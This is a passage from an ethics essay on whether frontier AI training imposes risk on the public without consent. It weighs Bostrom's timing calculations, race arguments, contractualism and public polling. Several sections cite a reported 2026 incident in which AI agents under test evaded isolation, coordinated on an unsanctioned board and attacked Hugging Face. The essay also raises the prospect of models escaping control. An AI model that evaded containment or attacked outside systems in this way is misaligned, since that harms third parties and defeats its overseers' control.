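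The argument held up well as a description of the economy at least until May 2026, when US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. It has held up less well as a reason for thinking that frontier training is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and neither does a model that its developer is still testing. In the July 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board despite measures to isolate them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody had trusted those agents with an important decision; they were still being tested, which is when bad systems are supposed to fail harmlessly. However, Hugging Face noticed the attack and survived it, which is what Narayanan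 and Kapoor mean by resilience.

Their framework also has an exception. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it" because, he says, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That is reassuring about jobs, but it doesn't address the fear that people could lose control of such systems.

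Critics of frontier training mostly worry about this exception. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement could bring enormous good and might also increase the risk of losing control. According to *6/4*, from the newsletter mtslive, by June 2026 frontier models could complete hours-long tasks unaided and solve open problems in mathematics, and were showing early signs of improving themselves. The models have advanced considerably since then.

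The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, rejects the framework more thoroughly. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly and that firm speed limits apply to its progress, and objects to labeling some dangers "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The last objection is persuasive, because a danger that only future systems could pose will look speculative until someone builds them. But it doesn't show that the danger is large. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams distinguishes where AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. Narayanan now disagrees with the critics mainly about speed, which is a weak basis for calling the risk negligible.

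### A sceptic who still wants the companies to stop

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, shows that someone can deny premise 2 and still condemn the companies. He was reacting to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

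Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (September 2026) that language models are too uneven for the agents built on them to become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the danger comes from agents that combine hacking tools, a model without guardrails, few checks on their actions, and days to run with no human watching. He compares equipping such agents to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog, and he wants the companies to stop building them.

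His doubt about superintelligence is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that models now do, and their uneven ability is only limited reassurance if they are good at breaking into computers. His proposal is better than his premise, but it has a drawback he doesn't mention. The July agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and if developers never gave a model hacking tools and time to use them, they would know less about what a criminal could do with it.

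### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other sceptics focus on who benefits from talk of catastrophe, more than on whether catastrophe is possible. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and he argues that AI executives talk about future harm so that politicians will pay less attention to discrimination and deepfakes. He recalls that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, did not observe one. By that September the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much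 of the Act.

James O'Sullivan adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that the story presents the companies as the only ones who can protect everyone from what the companies create. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) separates observable risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence, and argues that the idea of an "intelligence explosion" still has no empirical support after decades of discussion. That judgement is based on the record up to 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026.

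The sceptics are right that the companies have a conflict of interest, but a warning can be both self-serving and true, as Samrat X and Manoj Sharma observe in *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026). Bengio gives the same warning without a company to promote. The peer-reviewed version of the objection is also milder than its reputation suggests. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024) compares the alarm to a Buddhist tale in which a hare feels a fruit land on its head, decides the world is ending and starts a stampede, but it concludes that people should take extinction risk seriously alongside other concerns. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* also accepts that extreme risks are possible, but favours dealing with more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources.

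Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other concerns. Amber Sinha complains in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) that safety fears "completely hijacked" the policy conversation that September. But the Hugging Face incident, which helped set off those fears, also led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, so if the fear was meant to keep regulators away, it has not been very effective recently.

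Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues complain more specifically, in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), that investigators who speak of "rogue" agents overlook the managers who designed the test. The journalist Eoin Higgins argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. Both points are good, and both help the critics of frontier training, whose complaint has always been about what companies do to outsiders. A company that can't keep a test inside its own computers is exposing other people to risk, whatever its agents are called.

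### The cost of waiting

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts premise 2. He writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think that building this technology carries no risk, yet he considers building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. Clark doesn't say how much risk the advance is worth. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI catastrophe a serious subject, has tried to calculate it.

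Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that AI development is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence whose goals matched ours could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. So if *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

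(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom isn't recommending a 97% risk, since in practice people could also wait for safety research to make the launch less dangerous. When he adds that option, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Longer waits make sense if the initial risk is very high and research reduces it at a middling pace. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying.

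#### A five-year delay, worked through

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the only alternative is to wait five years. With Bostrom's figures, launching now gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. If the launch waits, and each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying per year, about 88% of people live to see it. Write *p* for the risk that remains by then. The average person can expect

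4.7 + 0.8825 × 1,400 × (1 − *p*)

years, where 4.7 is the time lived during the wait. If the delay reduces the risk to 15%, the answer is about 1,055 years, and waiting was a mistake. If it reduces the risk to 5%, the answer is about 1,178, and waiting was right. The break-even point is 9.7%, so the delay has to cut the risk by roughly half.

This counts only people who are already alive. We can also assume that future generations matter equally, that they would live ten times as many years in total as today's population would after a successful launch, and that something other than AI has a 0.1% chance per year of wiping out humanity. Under these assumptions, a delay would only slightly reduce the number of years we can expect future generations to live, while extinction would eliminate all of those years.

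| Whose lives count, and what success brings | A five-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% risk to below |
|---|---|
| People alive today, who would live 1,400 more years | 9.7% |
| People alive today, who would live 60 more years | 18.2% |
| People alive today (1,400 more years) and ten times as many future life-years | 18.8% |
| Almost entirely future generations | 19.6% |

The second row uses a more modest scenario that Bostrom also considers, in which superintelligence adds 20 years to average remaining life but does not stop ageing. The case for hurrying nearly disappears in this scenario, so it depends heavily on radical life extension, which is a strong assumption about a technology nobody has built.

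Bostrom knows how much future generations matter to the result. He cites his own earlier work showing that very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk and future people count, and in a forum note on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says he left that analysis for later. Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* did consider humanity as a whole, and Binder was surprised how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble. But in that model people should keep waiting until the yearly proportional gain in safety falls to the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If that other risk is 0.1%, the wait could be long. A defender can correctly reply that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live in distant millennia, though governments also don't usually plan for 1,400-year lives.

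Critics also object that the public hasn't consented, and this objection applies whatever the numbers are. Bostrom's patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas AI developers who believe the odds are good would impose the risk on eight billion people, many of them young and healthy, without asking them. Bostrom himself shows that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose than other people, and an average can't settle that conflict of interests. Societies let people impose small everyday risks on one another, but a one-in-ten chance of death is far larger. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and so has more to gain from an early launch than most people, calls the acceleration that Bostrom and Amodei favour "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

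Bostrom's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also has a problem. It means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers can then study the real system in a constrained environment. That is plausible, but the pause comes after the training run. If a model can escape while researchers are studying it, pausing at that point is too late to prevent the harm.

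### If careful developers stop, careless ones won't

A developer can accept the race argument without thinking that the risk is worth taking. It can wish that nobody were building superintelligence and still build it, on the grounds that a less careful company, or China, would otherwise build it first. mtslive quotes a laboratory, apparently Anthropic, as writing that slowing development to gain time "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, and reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said something similar. Governments make the argument more bluntly. Sinha recounts that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

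This argument has some merit. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, and several involve rivals. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, governments could exempt their militaries, and countries could sign an agreement and cheat. If only the most safety-conscious company stopped, the remaining companies would be more reckless on average.

But the existence of a rival isn't enough to justify competing. Suppose only the first superintelligence matters, and a careful company's version carries a 5% risk of catastrophe while its rival's carries 10%. If the rival would otherwise certainly succeed, the careful company halves the risk by winning. But if competition makes the careful company skip tests and its risk rises to 12%, everyone would be safer if it stayed out. Nobody outside the companies can check which case is real. Each developer can also convince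 itself that it is more careful than all its rivals, though at most one can be right.

The claim about China is also weaker if rivals can match a frontier model within months, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Winning would then give a lead of only a few months, which hardly seems worth a risk of extinction. A lead that short would be decisive only if AI could improve itself very quickly, and in that case the danger that worries the critics is greatest.

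Critics also reply that nobody consented to the race either. Two drivers racing through a village might each insist that he can't slow down because the other is a worse driver. Either may be right about the other, but the villagers never agreed to the race, and one driver's recklessness doesn't mean they consented to the other's. At best, the race argument excuses a company for not stopping alone, but not for opposing an agreement under which everyone stops.

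Such an agreement is conceivable. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were about to arrive, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He also describes a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions until a competitor catches up, which needs no treaty. Amodei's delay to Anthropic's next training run in November 2026 was a small step of this kind. A company that sincerely believes the race argument should want both options and say publicly what it would accept in return for stopping. The employees' request for the means to control the pace of frontier development was closer to this position than most of the industry's lobbying.

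### Learning from weaker systems

Many developers argue that releasing AI gradually, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, is safer than developing it in secret and then releasing a very powerful system all at once. They say gradual release lets people find a weak system's faults while those faults do little harm, and adjust their laws and habits before a stronger system arrives.

Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a long pause in training new models, ending the pause could bring a sudden leap in AI ability, and society would have missed its chance to get used to weaker systems. Anyone who wants to stop training therefore has to say what would happen to chips and algorithms in the meantime.

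The aftermath of the July incident partly supports the argument. The incident was an alarming failure, but it most likely did far less damage than a stronger system could have done. An independent report appeared within weeks, and several authorities opened investigations. If nobody had built agents that powerful, people would still be arguing about whether agents could coordinate an attack.

Still, these lessons help society only if someone acts on them. Narayanan and Kapoor call governments' resilience efforts to date underwhelming. By May 2026, the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency requirements and audits. And gradual release helps only if developers wait for the lessons of each step before taking the next, which frontier developers often don't do.

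The argument is also about release, but the critics object to training. A company can sell modest models to the public while using a much stronger one internally, so the public gets used only to the weaker models. Ordinary users had little chance to learn from Mythos, for example, because Anthropic held it back. For gradual release to answer the charge, developers would have to tell outsiders about their strongest models before relying on them, and be willing to hold back the next training run if the response was unfavorable.

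## Whether a whole population can consent to a risk

The charge that AI companies are running an experiment without consent assumes that they could have obtained that consent. If nobody could ever get eight billion people to consent to anything, it would be odd to fault the companies for failing to do so.

### One refusal among eight billion

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks a whole population can't consent to a risk in the way a patient consents to an operation. In a 2006 paper that Häggström quotes, he considers large engineering projects. If everyone affected by a project could refuse it as a patient can refuse an operation, one person could stop it. Without that right, some people would bear the risk against their will, and the procedure wouldn't be informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

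If everyone could veto the risks that others impose on them, each resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, because every car slightly raises the chance that somebody in the street will die. The drivers could in return forbid the residents to heat their houses with coal, since the smoke is bad for other people's lungs. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates". Aviation has the same problem, because the people under a flight path never agreed to the risk of a crash that passengers accept when they buy a ticket.

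If each person on Earth had a veto over a project that affects everyone, the project would be stopped even if almost everybody approved. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, there would be about eight objections on average, and the chance of none would be about 0.03%.

This is why Häggström asks only for collective consent. But Hansson's main complaint in the 2006 paper was that asking for consent lets the public only accept or reject a finished proposal, when people should also have a say in what the alternatives are. For instance, a vote on whether a company may start its next frontier training run would leave out the option of spending the same money on narrow systems.

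### Has everyone already agreed?

A defender of the companies might answer that people have consented through their actions. Pak-Hang Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, calls this *implied consent*, which means inferring that people accept one risk because they have accepted a similar one elsewhere. Roughly 40,000 Americans, about 1 in 8,500, die on the roads each year, and Americans still drive. By this reasoning, they would also accept a 1 in 8,500 chance per year of dying because of AI.

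Wong objects that the inference needs a common scale for both risks and assumes that people apply the same values in a market as elsewhere. It also leaves the decision to whichever experts draw the inference. The example is also flawed because a society can survive 40,000 road deaths but not the death of everyone.

People do not consent to the risk of a catastrophe by using a chatbot. They accept terms of service about data and liability, probably without reading them, and giving up the chatbot would not make them any safer. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A paying subscriber may have a slightly weaker complaint than other people, because subscriptions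 help fund the next training run. But helping to fund a risk isn't agreeing to it, and subscribers can't agree on behalf of people who have never used the product.

Voting is only slightly better evidence of consent. Munthe (1997), writing about nuclear power and the bridge between Sweden and Denmark, gives several reasons why voters may not have accepted the risks their government goes on to create. They may have given those issues little thought when they chose a party, or chosen it for its economic policy despite knowing it would create risks they didn't want. Or they may have voted for the other side. In a representative democracy, voters don't have to endorse every policy, because they authorise a government to decide for them. But the government then has to make the decision. If it has never examined a training run, neither it nor the people who elected it have authorised the run.

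Silence is the weakest evidence that a population has consented. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, the silence counts as agreement because everyone heard the question and could easily have answered. But AI companies seldom announce a frontier training run before it starts, and a person who objected would have nobody to tell.

### Paying people for the risk

If a whole population can't consent to a risk, compensation might still make the risk acceptable. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why a society shouldn't let people do dangerous things as long as they compensate anyone they harm. Useful activities could then continue, and whoever profited from them would have to pay for the damage. Endörfer, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, sees compensation as a way to compromise on highly beneficial activities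 that would be very costly to ban.

Nozick saw that this had limits, because people would live in fear of some harms even if they knew they would be compensated. A bigger problem here, which van de Poel's condition on repair also raised, is that compensation is impossible after human extinction. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk a reparable harm if it would exceed what anyone could realistically repair. This rule would also cover disasters far short of extinction. If an escaped model did several trillion dollars' worth of damage to the world's computer networks, its developer could not come close to paying for it.

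A developer could pay people in advance instead. If a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, and each life were valued at $1 million, far less than American regulators use, the developer would owe each person $100, or $800 billion in all. If the chance were 1%, it would owe $10,000 each, or $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. Such a bill would at least give companies a reason to find out how large the risk is. But it would be a forced sale, because somebody who would rather be safe than have the $100 still couldn't turn the offer down.

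### A right not to be put at risk

Some philosophers think people have a right not to be put at risk by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work shaped much of this debate, argued against this view. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) defends it, partly with Thomson's own ideas.

The best argument for a right against having risks imposed on us is a case of Russian roulette. Somebody loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. The man is unhurt and never finds out. Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that the man has surely still been wronged, and that a bystander would have been entitled to stop the gunman by force. If that is correct, companies could wrong people by carrying out a frontier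 training run even if it turns out to be harmless, which is what the critics claim.

Even making toast carries a minute risk of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, so a right against all risk would forbid every ordinary activity. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* calls this objection the "Paralysis Problem". Limiting the right to risks above some threshold gives strange results when many people share a risk. In an example Smith takes from McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harm, and the chance that at least one of them is harmed is nearly two in three. A threshold set between those two individual risks would forbid dumping the chemical in the pond but allow dumping it in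 the river.

McCarthy therefore drops the threshold and says that every risk imposition infringes a right, but some infringements are permissible. For example, a man who suddenly needs a drug to save his life may take a little from a neighbour who has plenty and is away on holiday, though he will owe compensation. In general, an infringement is permissible if its benefit sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder, and the burden of a risk is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Making toast easily passes this test. Speeding usually fails, unless the driver is taking an injured person to hospital, and some risks are so high that no benefit could justify them in normal circumstances.

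Smith reports the objection that this makes rights too weak, because a right hardly seems worth having if somebody's wish for toast can override it. It puts the burden of justification on the developer, as the critics want. But the argument then depends again on the size of the risk and of the benefit, which the two sides already disagreed about.

Smith's own solution is to judge some risks by normality as well as probability. If a revolver with one bullet fires, nobody needs a special explanation, however many chambers were empty, but if a toaster kills the neighbour, something unusual must have gone wrong. This test suits frontier training because nobody has to know the probability of a catastrophe to apply it. If a company built a system more capable than people, admitted that it had no reliable way to control it, and then lost control, few of the critics would be puzzled. Narayanan and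 Kapoor would be, because they think AI is a tool that people can control by ordinary means, so the two sides would also disagree about what counts as normal.

### What could each person reject?

The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a theory on which an action is right if one can justify it to every individual. Each person's complaint is considered separately, so small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a very serious loss to one. If the choice is between saving Ann's life and curing any number of mild headaches, one should save Ann. Contractualism therefore gives everyone some protection, but it doesn't let each person veto an action.

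Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by its outcome. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains the disagreement with a case by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Judged by the outcome, the second vaccine is worse, because about a thousand children would die, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally took this view. Frick judges by each child's prospects beforehand. If full health scores 10, a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives every child an expected score of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about a particular child would choose it. Scanlon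 has since changed his position and credited an early version of Frick's article.

Rüger thinks that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, which kills the person inside, or at the other 25, which leaves the hostages in them disfigured but at 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save that person. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, the single fatal shot gives each hostage better prospects (about 9.62 against 9.52), so Frick's view allows the killing. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a moral difference.

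This dispute matters less for extinction than for vaccines. The second vaccine will almost certainly kill some children and not others, whereas the worst kind of AI catastrophe would kill everyone if it happened and nobody if it didn't. Someone who judges by outcomes must therefore decide how much weight to give an outcome that may well never happen. Giving it full weight would again forbid toast, while weighting it by its probability gives much the same answer as Frick's.

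That answer can permit surprisingly large risks. Suppose a successful superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Compared with never building it, a launch improves the prospects of a person with 60 years left if the risk of death is below 25%, and those of a person with five years left if the risk is below 80%. So at a risk of 20%, one could tell everyone that the launch was in their interest. But Frick's argument requires the launch to be better for each person than *every* alternative, including waiting. If five years of safety research would halve the risk to 10%, the person with 60 years left can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 more years from launching now and 5 + 0.9 × 75 = 72.5 from waiting, ignoring the small chance of dying during the wait. Many of the oldest people would die waiting. Since no option is best for everyone, somebody has to weigh the complaints of the young against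 those of the old, and contractualism doesn't settle who that should be.

### Guessing what people would agree to

*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under specified conditions, for example if they were rational and didn't know their own place in society. It is more practical than actual consent because it doesn't require contacting eight billion people. The usual objection, which Wong takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that an agreement nobody made can't bind anyone. If the conditions were fair enough to make the answer binding, their fairness would be the reason it was binding, and the imaginary agreement would be redundant.

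Rational people also have different attitudes to risk. John Rawls, who made this way of thinking famous, expected people in this position to focus on the worst possible outcome, so they would refuse almost any gamble with extinction. His critic John Harsanyi expected them to maximise their average prospects, in which case they might accept Bostrom's calculation. Hansson points out that nobody has shown how people with such different rules would agree. Each side can claim everyone's hypothetical consent by imagining people who think as it does.

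Hansson makes a more concrete proposal, starting from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asking when something may override it. He answers that others may expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving meets this test because people endangered by other people's cars may also drive, or at least depend on goods that arrive by road. The exchange can be indirect, as when I live near a factory whose products you use and you live near one whose products I use. Hansson requires the system to be equitable because a system could work to everyone's advantage and still leave manual workers with nearly all the danger and only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

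The race to build frontier AI doesn't obviously meet the proposed standard. A farmer in Malawi exposes AI developers to no comparable danger in return, and nothing guarantees the farmer a fair share of the gains, though the race's defenders can say that cures for diseases would eventually reach everybody. The standard is attractive, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether a system meets it.

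### Geoengineering, the closest case

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Häggström thinks it is perhaps the closest comparison to advanced AI in the literature on consent. It would affect everyone, including future generations, nobody could opt out, and scientists couldn't be certain of the effects until it was tried on a large scale. However, a government could stop spraying, and the particles would fall out of the sky within a year or two, although the planet might then warm quickly. An AI model that has escaped or been stolen may be harder to recall.

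The Oxford Principles, guidelines for governing geoengineering, recommend that researchers notify and consult the people their work affects, "and ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of those people. Wong considers consent impractical if it means asking each individual, and sees no way to get it from people who don't exist yet. But Wong also criticises the argument that spraying must be undemocratic because individuals can't decide on it directly, which assumes that explicit consent is the only kind.

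Wong argues that the kind of consent people prefer depends on how they think a society should make decisions. Explicit consent appeals to those who want citizens to take part directly, and implied consent to those who trust markets. Those who are happy to let representatives decide may settle for hypothetical consent to the institutions. Wong describes how David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer recommended informed consent for geoengineering research in 2009 but had replaced it with political legitimacy by 2013. By then they thought a decision was legitimate if it came from legitimate institutions that represented everyone affected and respected their moral rights.

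Wong suggests two ways of choosing between these models, without settling on one model. The first starts from a theory of democracy and works out what kind of consent it requires. The second looks at the particular technology and at what the affected people believe about who should decide. I find the second more promising for a local project, such as painting a city's roofs white. It helps less with a frontier training run, because the company's decision to start the run or not applies to every country, even if one wants a referendum and its neighbour trusts its ministers to decide.

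Some of the writers Wong cites say that even research on geoengineering needs the public's approval, because a project with funding and momentum tends to move from the laboratory into use. The argument is stronger for frontier AI, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

Collective consent is therefore the most plausible candidate. Societies already use it for decisions that put unwilling people in danger, such as going to war or building nuclear power stations, and nobody has found another way to make such decisions without giving everyone a veto. The main objection is that a majority can't give up other people's lives for them. If two-thirds of the world voted for a dangerous run, more than 2.5 billion people would still have opposed it, and they would die with everyone else if it ended in catastrophe. Wong notes that consent can't normally justify slavery,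 and by the same reasoning there must be some level of risk that no vote could authorise.

### People with no vote

Even a perfectly run American referendum would leave out about 96% of humanity. This is a serious problem for Häggström's proposal of elections in which AI risk is a central issue, because most frontier companies are in the United States and China, and only the United States holds competitive national elections. Other governments would have to take part, as CERN's member states did for their collider, but on a much larger scale.

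The United Nations is the obvious body to ask for the world's consent, but its General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would fix that but create other problems, because some governments have never sought their own citizens' consent to rule. Still, a decision by most of the world's governments would answer Guterres's complaint that most nations have had no say.

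About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. In medicine, parents can consent for their children, but only within limits that protect the child. A father can consent to an operation his daughter needs, but not to enrolling her in a dangerous experiment because he finds the results interesting. If voters are acting partly as guardians, they too should have less freedom to gamble than if only their own lives were at stake.

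Future generations can't be consulted, and it may be a mistake to talk about their consent. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that the debate over whether descendants can consent to inherited genetic changes is "mired in philosophical confusion", and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict such engineering. If he is right, critics of frontier training shouldn't object that companies lack the permission of people who will live in 2200. They can object more simply that it is wrong to leave those people a ruined world, or to prevent anyone from being alive then. An official advocate for future generations could make that objection, but would be arguing for their interests rather than conveying their consent.

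### What Americans told the pollsters

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for public buy-in but doesn't specify how anyone would measure it. The institute reports that the statement had 134,015 signatures by June 2026, which is a lot for an open letter but only about one for every 60,000 people worldwide.

The Future of Life Institute released it with a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

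The 64% combines two different opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the institute gives money to its publisher, reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The other 34% would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. That conditional answer is easy to choose, since hardly anyone wants a machine more capable than people before it is safe.

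Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in a statement quoted by Fortune that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who didn't endorse unregulated development, even any who were unsure or wanted a fast but regulated programme. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, went further and presented the answers of 2,000 Americans as humanity's. He said in an institute statement that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

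Such figures can vary considerably with the wording of the question. In a YouGov poll taken after an earlier open letter called for a pause in AI development, 58–61% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI, depending on how the question was framed. Support was 51% in another survey, where nearly the same question included the fact that other technology leaders disagreed. The 2026 Pew question that Torres cites was about concern and excitement, not a pause.

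Better wording wouldn't turn a poll into consent. The respondents spoke only for themselves, had no duty to learn about the subject first, and knew their answers would have no effect. Nobody had agreed to be bound by the majority, so if 64% had told the institute that the companies should go ahead, the other 36% would have had the same complaint as before. But a poll can be evidence against the claim that the public has tacitly agreed. A company that relies on implied or hypothetical consent has to explain why only one American in twenty supported unregulated development.

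### What would count as authorisation

A legitimate authorisation would have to come from a public authority with the power to refuse a frontier training run before it starts, which some critics already want. Voters would need a real opportunity to learn what the authority was deciding and to replace the people in charge. The authority would have to be able to consider alternatives, such as a smaller run or a delay for safety research, because approving the only plan available is not much of a choice. It would also have to be able to withdraw its permission during the run or when the developer began using the model internally.

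No single country's institutions could give permission for everyone. A reasonable minimum would be an agreement among governments that together represent most of the world's people. Requiring every government to agree would bring back Hansson's veto, held by about 200 governments instead of eight billion people. The agreement would also need to limit the risk that any majority could approve, to protect children, dissenters and people whose governments don't represent them.

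This standard is demanding, and no government meets it for nuclear weapons, which also endanger people who never agreed to them. A partial version would still be worth having. If the American and Chinese governments each had to hear objections from other countries before publicly approving frontier training runs, most of the people at risk would still have no vote, but they would at least know which government was responsible.

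None of these institutions could do much without a credible account of the danger. Voters can authorise a power station because engineers can estimate how often one will fail and how far the damage would spread. Before anyone can ask the public to accept a first-of-kind experiment, someone has to estimate how much harm it could cause and how likely that harm is, with no earlier cases to draw on.

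## The atmospheric-ignition calculation before the first atomic bomb

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb had to make such an estimate in 1942, when one of them asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. People who worry about AI often retell the episode as a story of recklessness. Alex Zhao of OpenAI, commenting on the employees' open letter of July 2026, wrote that the bomb's makers thought it might burn up all the oxygen in the air and tested it anyway. He fears that competition with China will lead AI developers to take similar risks.

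The physicists were worried about nitrogen, not oxygen as the story has it. Most of those who had studied the question thought they had ruled the danger out well before the test, so the story is also misleading about their state of mind. It is harder to say whether their confidence was justified.

### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theoretical physicists at the University of California, Berkeley. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but Teller was more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. A year earlier Enrico Fermi had suggested to him that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start fusion in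 deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This became the idea behind the hydrogen bomb.

Teller then asked whether a bomb that could ignite deuterium could also ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy if they fuse. If the first fusions heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusions, the reaction might spread around the world.

Bethe was well placed to answer, since he had worked out how fusion powers the stars. In a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2023) reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Bethe came back within an hour and said "rubbish". The hour may be an embellishment, because Bethe didn't say how long he took.

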